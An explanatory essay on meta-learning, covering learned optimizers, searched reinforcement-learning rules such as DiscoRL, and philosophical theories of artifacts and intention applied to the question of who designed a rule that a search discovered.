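# Learned learning algorithms and what remains of the designer's intention

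## How a learning rule can itself be learned

Meta-learning, or learning to learn, is the branch of machine learning in which a computer search produces the procedure by which other models learn. For most of machine learning's history, researchers wrote that procedure themselves and could give a reason for most of its terms. Meta-learning has produced learned optimizers, which are small neural networks that compute how another network should change, and rules for learning from reward, such as those in *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025). Such a rule has designers in some sense, since people set up the search, but none of them wrote the rule, and it is not obvious what they intended it to be. The answer depends on which parts of the system they decided and which they left to the search.

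### Ordinary training

A model is a function with adjustable numbers in it. Those numbers are its parameters, and θ stands for all of them together. The loss is a single number that measures how badly the model does on some data, and training means changing θ until the loss is low. (In reinforcement learning, where a model learns from reward, the aim is a high reward instead.) Nobody can solve for the best θ directly in a large model, so training goes by small steps. The gradient is the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter. It points the way the loss rises fastest, and a short enough step the opposite way makes the loss smaller:

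new θ = θ − η × (gradient of the loss at θ)

The positive number η is the step size, or learning rate, and someone has to choose it. If it is too high, the loss jumps around and eventually diverges, according to *Gradient descent revisited via an adaptive online learning rate* (2018).

A learning rule is a procedure for changing a model's parameters in response to data or reward. Adam, the classic rule for training large models, uses running averages of past gradients and in effect gives each parameter its own step size. People designed both Adam and its newer rival, Muon. *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (Huang, Thérien and colleagues, July 2026) described hand-designed optimizers as still the dominant choice in practice, so rules found by search remain the exception.

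### Two loops

Searching for a learning rule takes two processes, one inside the other. The inner loop is the ordinary training of a model by a given learning rule. The outer loop changes the rule based on how well that training works. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes the outcomes of inner loops as the data points from which the outer loop learns. In *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the inner loop runs over the examples of one task, and the outer loop runs over a set of tasks.

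The meta-objective defines "turning out well" and is used by the outer loop to score each rule. The outer loop tries candidate rules on the meta-training tasks, and the search space is the set of rules it can produce. That set might be every value of one number, every setting of a small network's weights, or every program in some language. Kirsch (2025), in *Automating AI Research*, treats the search space separately from the search method, because most methods work with most spaces. After the search, people usually freeze the rule and run only the inner loop, on tasks not used in the search.

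### A step size found by search

Suppose a model has one parameter θ and a loss of ½aθ², a parabola whose lowest point is at θ = 0 and whose steepness is set by a. The gradient is aθ, so one gradient step with learning rate η multiplies θ by (1 − ηa). If a = 2, η = 0.1 and θ starts at 1, the step reduces θ to 0.8 and the loss from 1 to 0.64.

That single step was the inner loop. The outer loop adjusts η to reduce the loss after the step, which is the meta-objective. This loss is (1 − 2η)², and its derivative with respect to η is −4(1 − 2η), or −3.2 at η = 0.1. The derivative is negative, so a larger η would have given a lower loss. An outer gradient step needs its own step size. With a step size of 0.05, it moves η to 0.1 + 0.05 × 3.2 = 0.26. Starting again from θ = 1 with the new η, the inner loop ends at a loss of about 0.23. Each further outer step closes 40% of the remaining gap between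 η and 0.5. At η = 0.5, a single inner step reaches θ = 0, where the loss is 0.

The value 0.5 follows from choices a person made, though nobody typed it in. That person chose the form of the rule, with η as its only free number, the task (a = 2, starting from θ = 1), the score, and the way of searching, including the first guess of 0.1 and the outer step of 0.05. The first guess and the outer step affect only how fast the search reaches the answer, as long as the outer step stays below 0.25. The other choices fix the answer at 1/a. Someone could have worked this out with algebra beforehand, but anyone who skipped the algebra would have got the same 0.5 without knowing why. With a realistic search space, everybody is in that second position.

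The same η fails on a steeper task, with a = 10, because each step multiplies θ by 1 − 0.5 × 10 = −4. From a start of 1, the parameter goes to −4 and then 16, and the loss climbs from 5 to 80 to 1,280. The search had still minimized its score, which included no steep task. If the meta-training set contains both tasks and the score is their average loss after one step, the best η drops to about 0.103. That value nearly solves the steep task but leaves a loss of about 0.63 on the shallow one, hardly better than the first guess. The designer may have wanted a step size that copes with steep problems all along, but that wish affects η only if it is built into the tasks, the score or the search space.

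### From one number to a whole rule

Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent*, replaced the whole formula after the minus sign. Their update came from a small recurrent network, one that carries a memory from step to step. It takes in the gradient for a single parameter and puts out the change to that parameter, and copies of it with the same weights serve all the parameters of the model under training. If φ stands for the weights of this update network, the outer loop searches for the φ that minimizes

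average over tasks of [w₁ × loss after step 1 + … + w_T × loss after step T]

where T is the number of inner steps and the w's are weights that the researchers set. What they cared about was the loss at the end, which would make every w zero except the last. But then only the final step gives the search anything to learn from. So they set every w to 1, and the rule they got was the winner on a score they had adopted partly because it was easier to search with.

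The learned rule clearly beat the standard hand-designed ones on newly sampled ten-dimensional analogues of the parabola above. A second version, trained on a small digit-recognition network, still worked when the network was twice as wide or had another layer. It failed when the smooth function inside each unit was replaced with a ReLU, which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged. This is the same problem as with a = 10, except that nobody could have determined the limit from a formula.

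The choice of score can visibly affect how a learned rule behaves. VeLO, a learned optimizer from 2022, had the final loss as its meta-objective, and its outer loop took about 4,000 TPU-months (months of work by one specialised chip). Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026), in *Celo2*, observed that when VeLO trains a model, the overall size of the updates and parameters changes in an odd way, which they attribute to that objective. They scored their own rule on the average loss over the run, and under it these sizes change much as they do under an Adam variant. However, they also rescale every update to a standard size, which must explain much of the similarity. Their outer loop took 4.5 GPU-hours on four tasks with images of 8 × 8 pixels, and the rule then trained a language model of 1.3 billion parameters. In the parabola example a search chose the step size, but here the user sets it,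 because an earlier rule that also learned its own step-size schedule did not carry over to large models.

### How outer loops search

The parabola example differentiated the final score with respect to the rule, working back through every inner step. Over thousands of steps, these derivatives tend to explode or vanish. Researchers therefore cut training into short stretches, which biases the result towards rules that produce early gains. Evolution strategies avoid differentiation. In the version that Huang and colleagues use, the outer loop nudges the rule's weights in a random direction and in the opposite direction, runs the inner loop with each change, and shifts the weights towards whichever did better. Keeping track of past nudges removes the bias caused by the short stretches.

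Evolution can also work on a population of rules. In *The Evolution of Learning*, Chalmers (1990) evolved rules for training single-layer networks. The change in each connection was a weighted sum of four local quantities (the input, the output, the desired output and the connection's current strength) and their six pairwise products. Each rule therefore consisted of ten coefficients and an overall scale, encoded in 35 bits. Chalmers started with 40 random strings of bits. In every generation the program used each rule to train fresh networks on 20 tasks, copied the better rules more often, swapped stretches of bits between pairs and flipped one bit in a hundred. After 1,000 generations the best rules of ten runs averaged 92.3%, where 50% is chance, and they did almost as well on tasks outside the search. Perhaps one run in five arrived at the delta rule, a known standard method that changes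 a connection in proportion to its input times the error in the output. When the search used only one task, the winning rules averaged 89.7% on that task and 53% on new ones. Chalmers admitted that he had picked a formula that could express the delta rule, which makes its rediscovery less surprising.

Other evolutionary searches work on formulas or program code with no fixed length. These searches take a lot of computation. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* that the search behind Lion, an optimizer from 2023, evaluated 30,000 candidates in one run. Population-based training trains many models side by side, periodically overwrites the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and then randomly alters settings such as the step size. As Krueger and colleagues point out, this lets the outer loop select among the models'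 parameters directly, as well as among the settings that shaped them.

Reinforcement learning can also be used to search for a learning rule, which is easy to confuse with searching for a reinforcement learning rule. Andrychowicz and colleagues mention a 2016 system that used reinforcement learning to train a controller to select step sizes. The controller acts by changing how another model learns, and its reward depends on how well that model learns.

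The newest method has a language model propose the rule as code. Goldie and colleagues gave the model a hand-made algorithm to start from, a short description of the available inputs and the scores of earlier attempts. This kind of search tests tens of candidates, while evolution over formulas needs thousands, and people can read the result. In one test, the best proposal was very close to its starting point, Adam. In another, with a dozen less familiar inputs, the proposals failed badly. But Goldie and colleagues used o3-mini, a model from early 2025, and expected their advice to need revising as models improved. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, combines the two approaches by having language models rewrite candidates in an evolutionary search. *Discovering Multi-Agent Learning Algorithms with LLMs* describes its use on algorithms for games with hidden information.

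### Early history

The idea predates the computing power it needed. In his diploma thesis, *Evolutionary principles in self-referential learning, or on learning how to learn*, Schmidhuber (1987) applied the evolution of programs to itself, so that one level of search would improve the search below it. In *Metalearning Machines Learn to Learn (1987-)*, Schmidhuber (2020) reserved the term "true metalearning" for systems that can modify their own learning code in arbitrary ways. The step-size example would not qualify, and most learned optimizers probably would not either. Around 1990, in *Learning a synaptic learning rule*, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues treated the rule for changing a connection as a function with adjustable parameters, which gradient descent or a genetic algorithm could then fit. They were partly interested in rules that real neurons might follow. In *On the Search for New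 Learning Rules for ANNs*, Bengio, Bengio and Cloutier (1995) later studied how a rule fitted to some tasks performs on others. Andrychowicz and colleagues continued this work in 2016 with larger networks on both levels.

### Who writes what

Kirsch points out that these methods move the human work up a level, since people still have to design the search. Andrychowicz and colleagues, for instance, used Adam, an optimizer designed by people, for their outer loop. How much else people design depends on the method. It also differs in architecture search, which looks for a network's layout and usually doesn't change the learning rule.

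| Method | Data | Loss or reward on the task | Model architecture | Learning rule | Meta-objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-designed training | People | People | People | People | None; people compare rules themselves |
| Gradients through training (Andrychowicz and colleagues) | People | People | People | Gradient descent sets the weights of an update network that people laid out | People: loss summed over the run |
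| Evolution (Chalmers) | People | People | People | Mutation and selection set eleven numbers in a formula of Chalmers's choosing | People: mean score over 20 tasks |
| Reinforcement learning (step-size controller) | People | People | People | The controller sets the step size; people write the rest | People, as the controller's reward |
| Language-model proposals (Goldie and colleagues) | The agent's own play, in simulators that people built | People | People | The language model rewrites part of an algorithm that people wrote | People: total reward of the agents after training |
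| Architecture search | People | People | The search, from components that people supply | People | People: usually accuracy after training |

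## What it is to intend a design

In most of these methods, people choose the score and the set of candidates, and a search determines the rest of the learning rule. Whether they intended the resulting rule depends on what it is to intend a design. Philosophers have argued about that for decades, mostly using everyday objects such as chairs and can-openers as examples.

A design intention is what a maker means a thing to be and do, including how the maker means it to do it. The maker of a hand-written rule intends all of these. Adam's designers meant to make an optimizer that would train models well by keeping running averages of past gradients. The person who searched for a step size on the parabola wanted the learning rate that would minimize the loss after one step, but had no view on whether the rate should be 0.5. So a design intention can be definite about what a thing is for and leave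 open how it works.

### One action, many descriptions

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe argued in *Intention* (1957) that an action is intentional under some descriptions and not under others. Her test is whether the question "Why?" applies, in the sense that asks for a person's reason and not for a cause. A man may be sawing a plank without knowing that it is Smith's. If someone asks why he is sawing, he has an answer. If someone asks why he is sawing Smith's plank, he can say he didn't know that he was. The question then doesn't apply, so he isn't sawing Smith's plank intentionally.

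The same test applies to the 2016 update network. Andrychowicz and colleagues could say why they added up the loss over all the steps, since otherwise the search could have learned only from the last step. But if one weight in the network had ended at 0.31, nobody could have said why it was not 0.29, except that gradient descent left it there, which is a cause rather than a reason. The work was therefore intentional as "training an optimizer" but not as "giving this weight this value".

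Anscombe also held that people know what they are doing intentionally without observing it. Researchers usually find out what a learned optimizer does by running it and taking measurements, which would suggest that they did not intend how it works. This is weak evidence by itself, since engineers also test things that they designed in every detail. Bamford (2021) writes in *Function and forethought in design* that people test a prototype to find out whether the effects they imagined are real. The makers of a learned optimizer do this when they check that the loss goes down, but they often have no imagined version of its inner workings to compare with the real ones.

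### What people intend and what they only foresee

People who run a large outer loop foresee that it will heat the machine room, but they don't intend the heat. Michael Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) gives a practical test for telling the two apart. Someone who intends an outcome looks for ways to bring it about and changes course if it seems unlikely to happen, while someone who only foresees it does neither. Researchers who cut training into short stretches know that this favours learning rules that make early gains. By Bratman's standard they do not intend that bias, and some have worked hard to remove it.

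The contents of a discovered rule fit neither category well. Nobody foresaw them in detail, but they aren't a by-product like the heat, because they are the means of reducing the loss. Ordinarily a person who intends an end also intends the means they pick. Here people intend the end and intend that there be some means, but they use a procedure to select them.

That makes "whatever scores best" a peculiar thing to intend. A government that holds a competition for an opera house intends to build the winning entry. In Sydney the winner was Jørn Utzon's, but it doesn't follow that anyone in the government intended its famous roof before seeing the drawings. If another entry had won, building it would have fulfilled the original intention just as well. Likewise, if the search had found a different set of weights that scored better, the researchers would have kept those weights without regret.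 They intend the rule to win a particular contest, whatever the rule turns out to contain.

The comparison fails in two ways. Once the jury has chosen, the government can study the drawings and decide to build that particular roof, but people often can't read a learned optimizer as they can a drawing. Also, Utzon intended the roof from the start, while a search may find a design that nobody intended beforehand.

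### Theories that make artifacts depend on intentions

On the standard philosophical definition, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Artifact*, an artifact is an object that someone made intentionally, by modifying some material, for a purpose. Wood shavings fail the first condition, since the carver meant to make something else. The philosopher Risto Hilpinen stated this condition in terms close to Anscombe's. Someone must have produced the object intentionally under some description, and at least one such description must specify what sort of thing it is. On this view, a village that grew house by house is not an artifact if nobody ever meant to make a village.

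*Realism and Human Kinds* (Thomasson, 2003) sets stricter conditions. To make a thing of kind K, a maker must have a substantive idea of what a K is, try to give the object the features that matter for being a K, and largely succeed. Thomasson imagines someone who claims to be making a "whitzool" but can explain the word only as "one of these". On this account, that person isn't yet making anything. A maker needs "a structured intention regarding a number of properties", and those properties set the standard by which the attempt succeeds or fails. They can be functional, structural, aesthetic or historical, and the list can be loose.

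Simon Evnine's *Making Objects and Events* (2016) describes an artifact as the result of a maker imposing their mind on some matter. *Artifacts' Intention-Essentialism and The Production of Negative and Queer Objects* (Solís, 2025) reports that, on this view, the creative act consists of an intention and the labour it guides. The first specimen of a new kind must also be able to do what its maker intends that kind to do.

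The makers of a learned optimizer probably meet Thomasson's demand for the kind *optimizer*. "A rule that scores well" does better than the whitzool because it comes with a very exact standard of success. Researchers also have a substantive idea of an optimizer as something that takes in gradients and puts out changes to parameters. In the 2016 work they fixed some of the structure too, such as a memory and a single set of weights for all the parameters. Thomasson does not require a complete plan at the outset. The idea can form while the maker is tinkering, as long as it is at some stage definite enough to judge the product by. She also counts people who design manufacturing machinery as makers of what it produces, along with customers who order a product under a "quite specific description".

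They probably fail for any narrower kind. Some runs of Chalmers's evolutionary search arrived at the delta rule, but the search scored candidates on how well networks learned, not on their similarity to that rule. If being a delta rule required an intention to make one, those runs would not have produced the delta rule. That is hard to believe, since the coefficients alone seem to determine whether something is the delta rule. Thomasson can avoid this result because she restricts her theory to words that apply only to artifacts as such. She excludes descriptions like "seven inch aluminum cylinder", which a thing could satisfy without anyone having meant it to, and "delta rule" looks like such a description. On this reading, the theory covers the claim that people made an optimizer, but not claims about which formula the optimizer contains.

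Evnine's version is harder to satisfy because of its labour requirement. In an outer loop, the researchers work on the tasks, the code and the score. A computer then does the work that gives the rule its particular features, and the researchers' intention guides that work only through the score.

### A design brief and a meta-objective

Architects have long worked from a design brief, a document that sets out what a building must do but not how it should do it. Bamford argues that a designer's intentions rest, or ought to rest, on the brief. In its general form, a brief is a set of requirements R that an artifact must meet under the set of conditions C that people expect when it comes into use. Some of these requirements concern what the artifact is supposed to do, and its function is to meet those requirements under C. Bamford cites guidance from the Australian Institute of Architects that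 a brief should not propose specific design solutions.

This looks much like the set-up of a search. The meta-objective corresponds to R and the meta-training tasks to C, and neither contains a solution. If the parallel holds, people can fully intend the function of a discovered rule with no idea how it works. Building regulation already works partly this way. The Building Code of Australia lists ready-made solutions, such as exits with a total width of 1.25 metres for a spectator stand that holds 120 people and 3 metres for one that holds 280. It also accepts a novel arrangement if tests or calculations show that it meets the performance requirements. An engineer who trains a model with Adam is like a builder who takes the width from the list, and an engineer who adopts a discovered rule after testing it is like a builder who uses a novel arrangement that has passed its tests.

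A brief differs from a meta-objective, though, because the people who work from it can fill the gaps if it is vague, incomplete or unwritten. Bamford gives the example of a consumer authority that expects products to do whatever someone would normally expect of them. An outer loop uses only the explicit score. An assistant who took over the search for a step size might have guessed that it should also cope with steep problems, but the outer loop had no way to. A good brief also covers unwanted effects. Designers of train seats allow for passengers who jump on them, and designers of a stadium have to think about the noise next door. A meta-objective covers such effects only if someone thought of them and found a way to measure them.

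The conditions also differ. C describes future conditions, so choosing it takes forethought, whereas meta-training tasks are problems that someone already has. Whoever uses the resulting rule on a new model is betting that the new problem resembles the old ones, and no part of the search makes that judgement for them.

The largest difference is that an architect turns a client's brief into a design, and it is unclear whether anyone does this in meta-learning. Bamford describes Anderton House, a small family home in Devon. The husband wanted to keep working in the living room, but his wife could not stand the mess. She insisted on a separate study, which he admitted he probably wouldn't use. The architects left out the study and put in an open-topped box four steps above the living area, where he could see the view and low walls hid his papers. Both clients doubted that it would work, but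 three weeks after moving in they called it the best thing about the place. They had intended a house that would end their quarrel, but it was the architects who intended the box. Researchers in meta-learning are in the clients' position. A meta-objective may therefore be a decent substitute for a brief, but a brief is only part of a design intention.

### Juvshik on automated production

*Artifacts and Mind-Dependence* (Juvshik 2021) responds to an objection to the thesis that something is an artifact of kind K only if someone intended to make a K and succeeded. The objection is that machines now make most things without anyone intending each one. Under the thesis, an intention somewhere in the causal history is not enough. A carpenter's great-grandparents intended to have a child, and the carpenter's chairs would not exist otherwise, but the great-grandparents did not make the chairs.

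Juvshik's test case is a frozen-yogurt factory where machines measure, heat, mix, pasteurise and cool the ingredients, and people do little more than load them. If a sufficiently sophisticated AI runs the factory, the AI intends to make frozen yogurt. In 2021, Juvshik thought that no such AI existed yet but that one probably would soon. The argument for a factory run only by simple programs goes roughly as follows.

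1. An artifact of kind K needs an intention to make a K, but that intention need not be the immediate cause of the K.
2. The people who build the factory want frozen yogurt, and they build the factory as a means of getting it.
3. People who build something as a means of producing Ks thereby have an indirect intention to make Ks.
4. That intention governs the many activities that go into production, and the yogurt comes out much as they meant it to.
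5. So the yogurt is the successful product of an intention to make frozen yogurt. The intention is there, just not where one would first look.

Juvshik does not state the third premise in that general form, but the argument needs something like it, and it is the weak point. Juvshik calls the yogurt a "foreseeable and intended consequence" of building the factory, but a consequence can be foreseeable without being intended, as the factory's waste water is. The builders both expected and wanted the yogurt, so the difference doesn't affect that case. It does matter for a discovered rule, because nobody could foresee its contents or wanted those contents in particular.

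The argument's conclusion about a discovered rule depends on what K stands for. If K is *optimizer*, all the premises seem to hold. The researchers want an optimizer, know what would count as one, and build the outer loop to get it. If K is *optimizer that works in this particular way*, the second premise is false, because nobody wanted such a thing before it existed. Juvshik's reasoning therefore implies that there is an intention behind every learned optimizer, and that this intention is exactly as detailed as the description the researchers had in mind beforehand.

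The argument also looks stronger than it is because frozen yogurt has a recipe. Somebody worked out the mixture of milk fats, sugar, gelatin, air and culture before the factory opened, and the machines repeat known steps. In a footnote, Juvshik considers a case closer to meta-learning, in which a machine-learning algorithm works out for itself how to make frozen yogurt without being anything like a person. Juvshik offers two suggestions and leaves both open. The product might become frozen yogurt only when somebody adopts it as such, as driftwood can become a wine rack, in which case the relevant intention comes after the product exists. Or the algorithm's programmer might resemble an inventor who proceeds by trial and error and relies on a chancy process, in which case the intention comes before. Even this case is easier than a discovered rule, because only the method is new, and everybody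 already knows what frozen yogurt is and can taste whether the machine has got it right. When the product is itself a method, knowing what it is for leaves much more about it unspecified.

A related objection uses the philosopher Hilary Kornblith's example of Harry, who makes carabiners in a factory all day and has no idea what they are for. Juvshik replies that "maker" can mean the person who designed a thing, assembled it, or guided its assembly according to the design, and that the designer's intention is the one that counts. With a learned optimizer, the outer loop assembles the rule and the researchers guide the assembly, but they have no design to follow, at least none that covers the rule's workings. So the fact that people built the search doesn't show that the rule had a designer in the sense Juvshik needs.

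In another of Juvshik's examples, someone who plants an acorn on purpose is partly responsible for the oak, but their intention is no part of what makes it an oak. Meta-learning seems to lie between the acorn and the factory. Unlike the planter, who has no say in how the oak grows, researchers decide a learned optimizer's inputs, outputs and objective. But they have no recipe for the optimizer, and the more their search space leaves open, the more their role resembles the planter's.

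### The case against intention

Some philosophers think that all of this gives makers too much credit. Beth Preston (2013) attacks the "centralized control" model, in which a designer first forms a complete plan and others then carry it out. *Artifacts and the Limits of Agentive Authority* (Koslicki, 2023) describes her alternative, in which people improvise throughout and their plans are always incomplete. On Preston's view, a thing has one type of function because of what it can currently do within a larger system, and another because people have used and copied things like it for a particular effect. A newly invented can-opener has the first type of function if it opens cans, whatever its inventor intended, and has no function if it doesn't.

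Preston's view is simple to apply to discovered rules. A rule that lowers the loss has the function of lowering the loss, and nobody needs to search for an intention. The view can do without intentions as long as the product works, but it has trouble with failures. Bamford points to the lotions that people once bought for baldness. They neither grew hair nor made men taller, but they failed only at growing hair, because that was all anyone wanted them to do. Likewise, when an outer loop produces a useless rule, the rule is a failed optimizer rather than a failed spell-checker only because the researchers were trying to get an optimizer.

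Koslicki thinks that both makers and users get too much authority, and argues for more attention to the object itself. Suppose, in one of her cases, that Alexander Graham Bell meant the telephone as an aid for people with poor hearing, and that users then made it into a device for talking over long distances. A defender of makers' intentions might redescribe Bell's aim more broadly, as turning sound into electronic signals for whatever use. Koslicki objects that Bell had something more specific in mind. This is a good objection, but it applies less to the makers of learned optimizers, because their aim often was that general. It is more tempting to credit them afterwards with a specific plan that they never had.

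Her example of a baker does apply. A baker can make twelve cookies with a single intention that doesn't distinguish between them. Chalmers ran his search ten times with the same aim and got different rules. The rules that mutation and selection discarded came from that aim too. So the scores, not the intention behind the search, explain what sets the winning rule apart from the runner-up.

Solís raises a different objection, that intention-based theories make it too easy to create new kinds of thing. Suppose someone defines a "not-chair" as an object whose function is to be unsuitable for sitting on, then works on some material until nobody could sit on it. By Evnine's standards, this person had an intention, put in labour and got a product that does its job. Not-chairs would therefore be a new kind of artifact, which Solís finds unacceptable. Evnine could reply that not-chairs do exist,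 but Solís answers that this would fill the world with needless objects and base their nature on a negative property, something many philosophers reject. Some undisputed artifacts do have a similar function, such as the studs people put on ledges to stop others from sitting there. Still, the objection suggests that the theories' requirements may be easy to meet. Anyone can define a kind as "whatever passes test T", run a search, and truthfully claim to have intended the result, but we would learn almost nothing about the result from that claim.

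Juvshik also softened his view in a later paper, *On the Social Nature of Artifacts*. He drops the claim that the maker's intention is always necessary and allows a social group's acceptance to take its place. In one example, a child tries to make pancakes and judges them a failure because they don't match the picture in the recipe, but her parents eat them as pancakes anyway. On the new view they are pancakes, because the parents' looser idea of a pancake prevails. A research community could presumably do the same for a rule that its makers had judged a failure.

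The environmental philosopher Steven Vogel doubts that there was ever a contrast to explain. Building anything, he writes, takes "black boxes all the way down", since every builder relies on processes they neither designed nor understand. Bakers used yeast for thousands of years before anyone knew what it was. This is a fair warning against assuming that hand-written rules are fully understood. Adam's designers did not fully know how it would behave in a huge model, but they wrote its formula and could give a reason for each term. Bakers did not understand one of their materials, whereas the unknown part of a learned optimizer is what would ordinarily be the design.

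### Where the intention could be

Suppose a team has trained an optimizer and can't explain how it works. There are at least four accounts of what became of the team's design intention, and different accounts may fit different systems.

The team may have a displaced design intention, one directed at the search rather than at the rule it produced. They designed the tasks, the score and the search space, and can answer Anscombe's question "Why?" about each. On this account, they intended only these things, and the rule resulted from their design much as the oak resulted from the planting. If the account is right, the team should be able to give reasons for how they built the search but not for the features of the rule, and a disappointing rule should count first of all as evidence that the search was badly built.

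The team's intention may instead still be about the rule, but less specific. In that case the team did design this optimizer, though only in outline, much as the clients at Anderton House had only a general idea of wanting a place to work that would not spoil the view. The team deserves credit for the design only if the rule has features, beyond a good score, that the team required and had reasons for.

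A third possibility is that the intention passed to whatever did the searching. Gradient descent and random mutation are poor candidates, since neither has reasons for anything. A language model that proposes a change and explains why it should help is a better candidate, though its explanation might not be why it proposed the change.

Alternatively, the team may have intended the rule to work without anyone intending how it works. Its contents are there because they scored well, much as a porcupine has its spines because natural selection favored them.

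## Reinforcement learning rules whose contents nobody chose

DiscoRL is a method for finding reinforcement learning rules, which Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2025. Every agent that learns by one of these rules has to make certain predictions, but the team deliberately did not specify what the predictions should be about, to leave room for kinds that no researcher had thought of. Some other teams leave the workings of a learning rule open because they never had a view about them. Because the DiscoRL team did so on purpose, their method is a good test of whether people can intend a result without intending the method that produces it.

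### What an agent predicts

In reinforcement learning, an agent is a program that acts in an environment, such as a video game, and receives rewards, such as points. Its policy, π, assigns a probability to each action it could take next. Rewards often arrive long after the actions that led to them, so most rules also train the agent to predict something, usually a value, which is the total reward to expect from the current situation onwards, with later rewards counting for less. An action value, q, is the same prediction given a particular first action.

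Most rules train values, which are predictions of future reward, by bootstrapping. This means correcting a prediction with a later prediction instead of waiting for the game to end. Suppose an agent scores 1 point and reaches a situation it values at 5. If a reward loses a tenth of its value with each step of delay, the target for the previous situation is 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5. Researchers devised this formula, and the agent's output predicts reward because it is trained to match this target. Training it on a different target would make it predict something else.

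### How DiscoRL works

The agent in DiscoRL is a neural network with five outputs. One is the policy. Two others are the action value q and an auxiliary prediction p of the agent's own policy one step later. People wrote the target formulas for q and p, so both have a fixed meaning. Nobody gave a meaning to the remaining two outputs, which are y, a list of numbers that depends on the current situation, and z, a list that depends on both the situation and the action.

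The learning rule is a separate network, called the meta-network. According to Asystemoffields, it has 754,778 parameters in *disco-103*, a public copy of the weights.

1. The agent plays for a short stretch. The meta-network receives the rewards, the points at which an episode ended, and the agent's outputs at every step. It does not receive the screen.
2. A recurrent network works through the stretch backwards, so that what it computes for one moment can depend on what happened afterwards.
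3. For each moment, the meta-network puts out a target for the policy (π̂), a target for y (ŷ) and a target for z (ẑ).
4. A gradient step changes the agent's parameters, θ, to bring its outputs closer to these targets.

The agent's loss is therefore a sum of distances:

loss(θ) = D(π̂, π) + D(ŷ, y) + D(ẑ, z) + loss for q and p

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions match and grows as they become more different. If an agent chooses between two actions with probabilities of 0.5 each, and the target is 0.8 and 0.2, the divergence is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5), or about 0.19. One gradient step of size 1, on the raw scores that the network converts into probabilities, moves the policy to about 0.65 and 0.35 and reduces the divergence to about 0.06. The arithmetic is the same for y and z, but nobody can say in advance what their probabilities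 represent.

No hand-written part of this makes the agent prefer actions with a high q. The meta-network receives the action values and has to turn them into policy targets. The link between y and the agent's behaviour is even looser, because the numbers in y affect the policy only if the meta-network uses them to compute later targets. If it didn't, the agent would still be trained to match its targets for y, but this would serve no purpose.

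The search starts from random weights, φ, for the meta-network, so the first targets are random too. A large population of agents then learns in parallel, each in its own environment and all from the same meta-network. The outer loop works out how a small change in φ would have altered their rewards:

slope of reward in φ ≈ average over agents of (effect of φ on θ) × (effect of θ on reward)

The program finds the effect of φ on θ by differentiating back through 20 successive updates of each agent. It finds the effect of θ on reward by having the updated agents play some more. The product of these two effects is the meta-gradient. The meta-objective is the reward that the whole population collects, and it includes no term that scores what y or z mean.

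Twenty updates are a small part of an agent's lifetime, which was 20 million to 200 million steps in these searches. The window slides forward as the agents learn, so the outer loop covers both new and well-trained agents. But the short window still biases it towards early gains.

### How well the rules perform

The first large search used 57 Atari games, a long-standing benchmark, and produced a rule called Disco57. Scores on these games are usually scaled so that 0 is random play and 1 is a human tester's score. Disco57's interquartile mean, which is the average after dropping the best and worst quarters of the results, was 13.86. This was higher than that of any published hand-designed rule, and Disco57 took less time than MuZero, an earlier DeepMind system that plans ahead with a learned model of the game.

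The search had used those same games, so the team also froze φ and trained new agents on other games. Disco57 beat the published methods on ProcGen, a set of games with computer-generated levels, and was competitive on Crafter, a survival game. On NetHack, a dungeon game that is notoriously hard for computers, it would have come third in a 2021 competition, without the hand-made subtasks or extra rewards that people often add.

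A second search added ProcGen and 30 three-dimensional tasks, for 103 environments in all. The resulting rule, Disco103, did about as well as the first rule on Atari and better on every other benchmark. It reached human level on Crafter and came close to MuZero on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban.

The best Atari rule appeared after about 600 million steps per game. A full training run for one agent is 200 million steps, so the search needed the equivalent of about three runs per game, probably fewer than researchers use when they develop a rule by hand. But this figure excludes any experiments used to design the search, and the search took a lot of computation, using 1,024 specialised processor cores for 64 hours. *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026) puts the total number of steps at roughly 34.2 billion.

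When the team ran the search on 57 simple grid worlds instead of Atari games, the resulting rule was much weaker on Atari. Gaspard ran a search on sixteen artificial games whose dynamics and rewards came from random neural networks. The resulting rule beat its untrained starting point on all 26 test games but trailed DQN, a hand-designed rule from 2015, on most of them, including all six human-made games. Gaspard's search used less than 1% as many steps as the one for Disco57, so the artificial games may not be the reason its rule trailed DQN.

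Gaspard also trained small agents with Disco103 for 4 million steps each. They did better than DQN on two of the six human-made games and worse on the other four, which suggests that the record scores depend partly on large agents and long training. The searches used agents that learned alone, but *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (Luo and Li, 2026) tests Disco103 with teammates that are also learning.

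### What the unassigned predictions came to track

The idea of a prediction without a preset meaning goes back to Learned Policy Gradient, which *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) introduced. Its agents had a policy and a y of 30 numbers, but no z, q or p. The search used small grid worlds and chains of choices in which the first action determined a reward at the end. The rule it found trained Atari agents that beat human scores on 14 games, but it performed worse overall than the better hand-designed rules.

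Since nobody had supplied a value function, the team wanted to know whether y had become one. They held an agent's policy fixed in a new grid world, let the rule train only y, and fitted a small network that converted y into the true values. This worked almost as well as starting from values trained by a standard hand-designed method. The network could also recover values that discounted future rewards more steeply than the rule had, which was not possible from the standard method's single number. Two copies of y with different random starting points also converged to nearly the same numbers, although the set-up didn't guarantee this. The search had therefore more or less rediscovered the value function, in a form that holds more information than the standard one.

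In DiscoRL, the team supplied the action values themselves, which the *Nature* paper says was meant to encourage the search to find new concepts through y and z. Their analysis of Disco57 suggests that this worked. The predictions in y and z often spiked shortly before important events, such as a large reward. They carried information about the policy's future entropy, a measure of how evenly the policy spreads its probability over the actions. They also depended on different parts of the screen than the policy and the action values did. When the researchers altered later predictions, the current targets changed, so the rule had begun to bootstrap from predictions that people had left undefined.

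These findings show what y and z correlate with, but they don't define y and z. Researchers condensed the learned rule behind *Discovered Policy Optimisation* into a formula, but nobody has yet done so for this rule.

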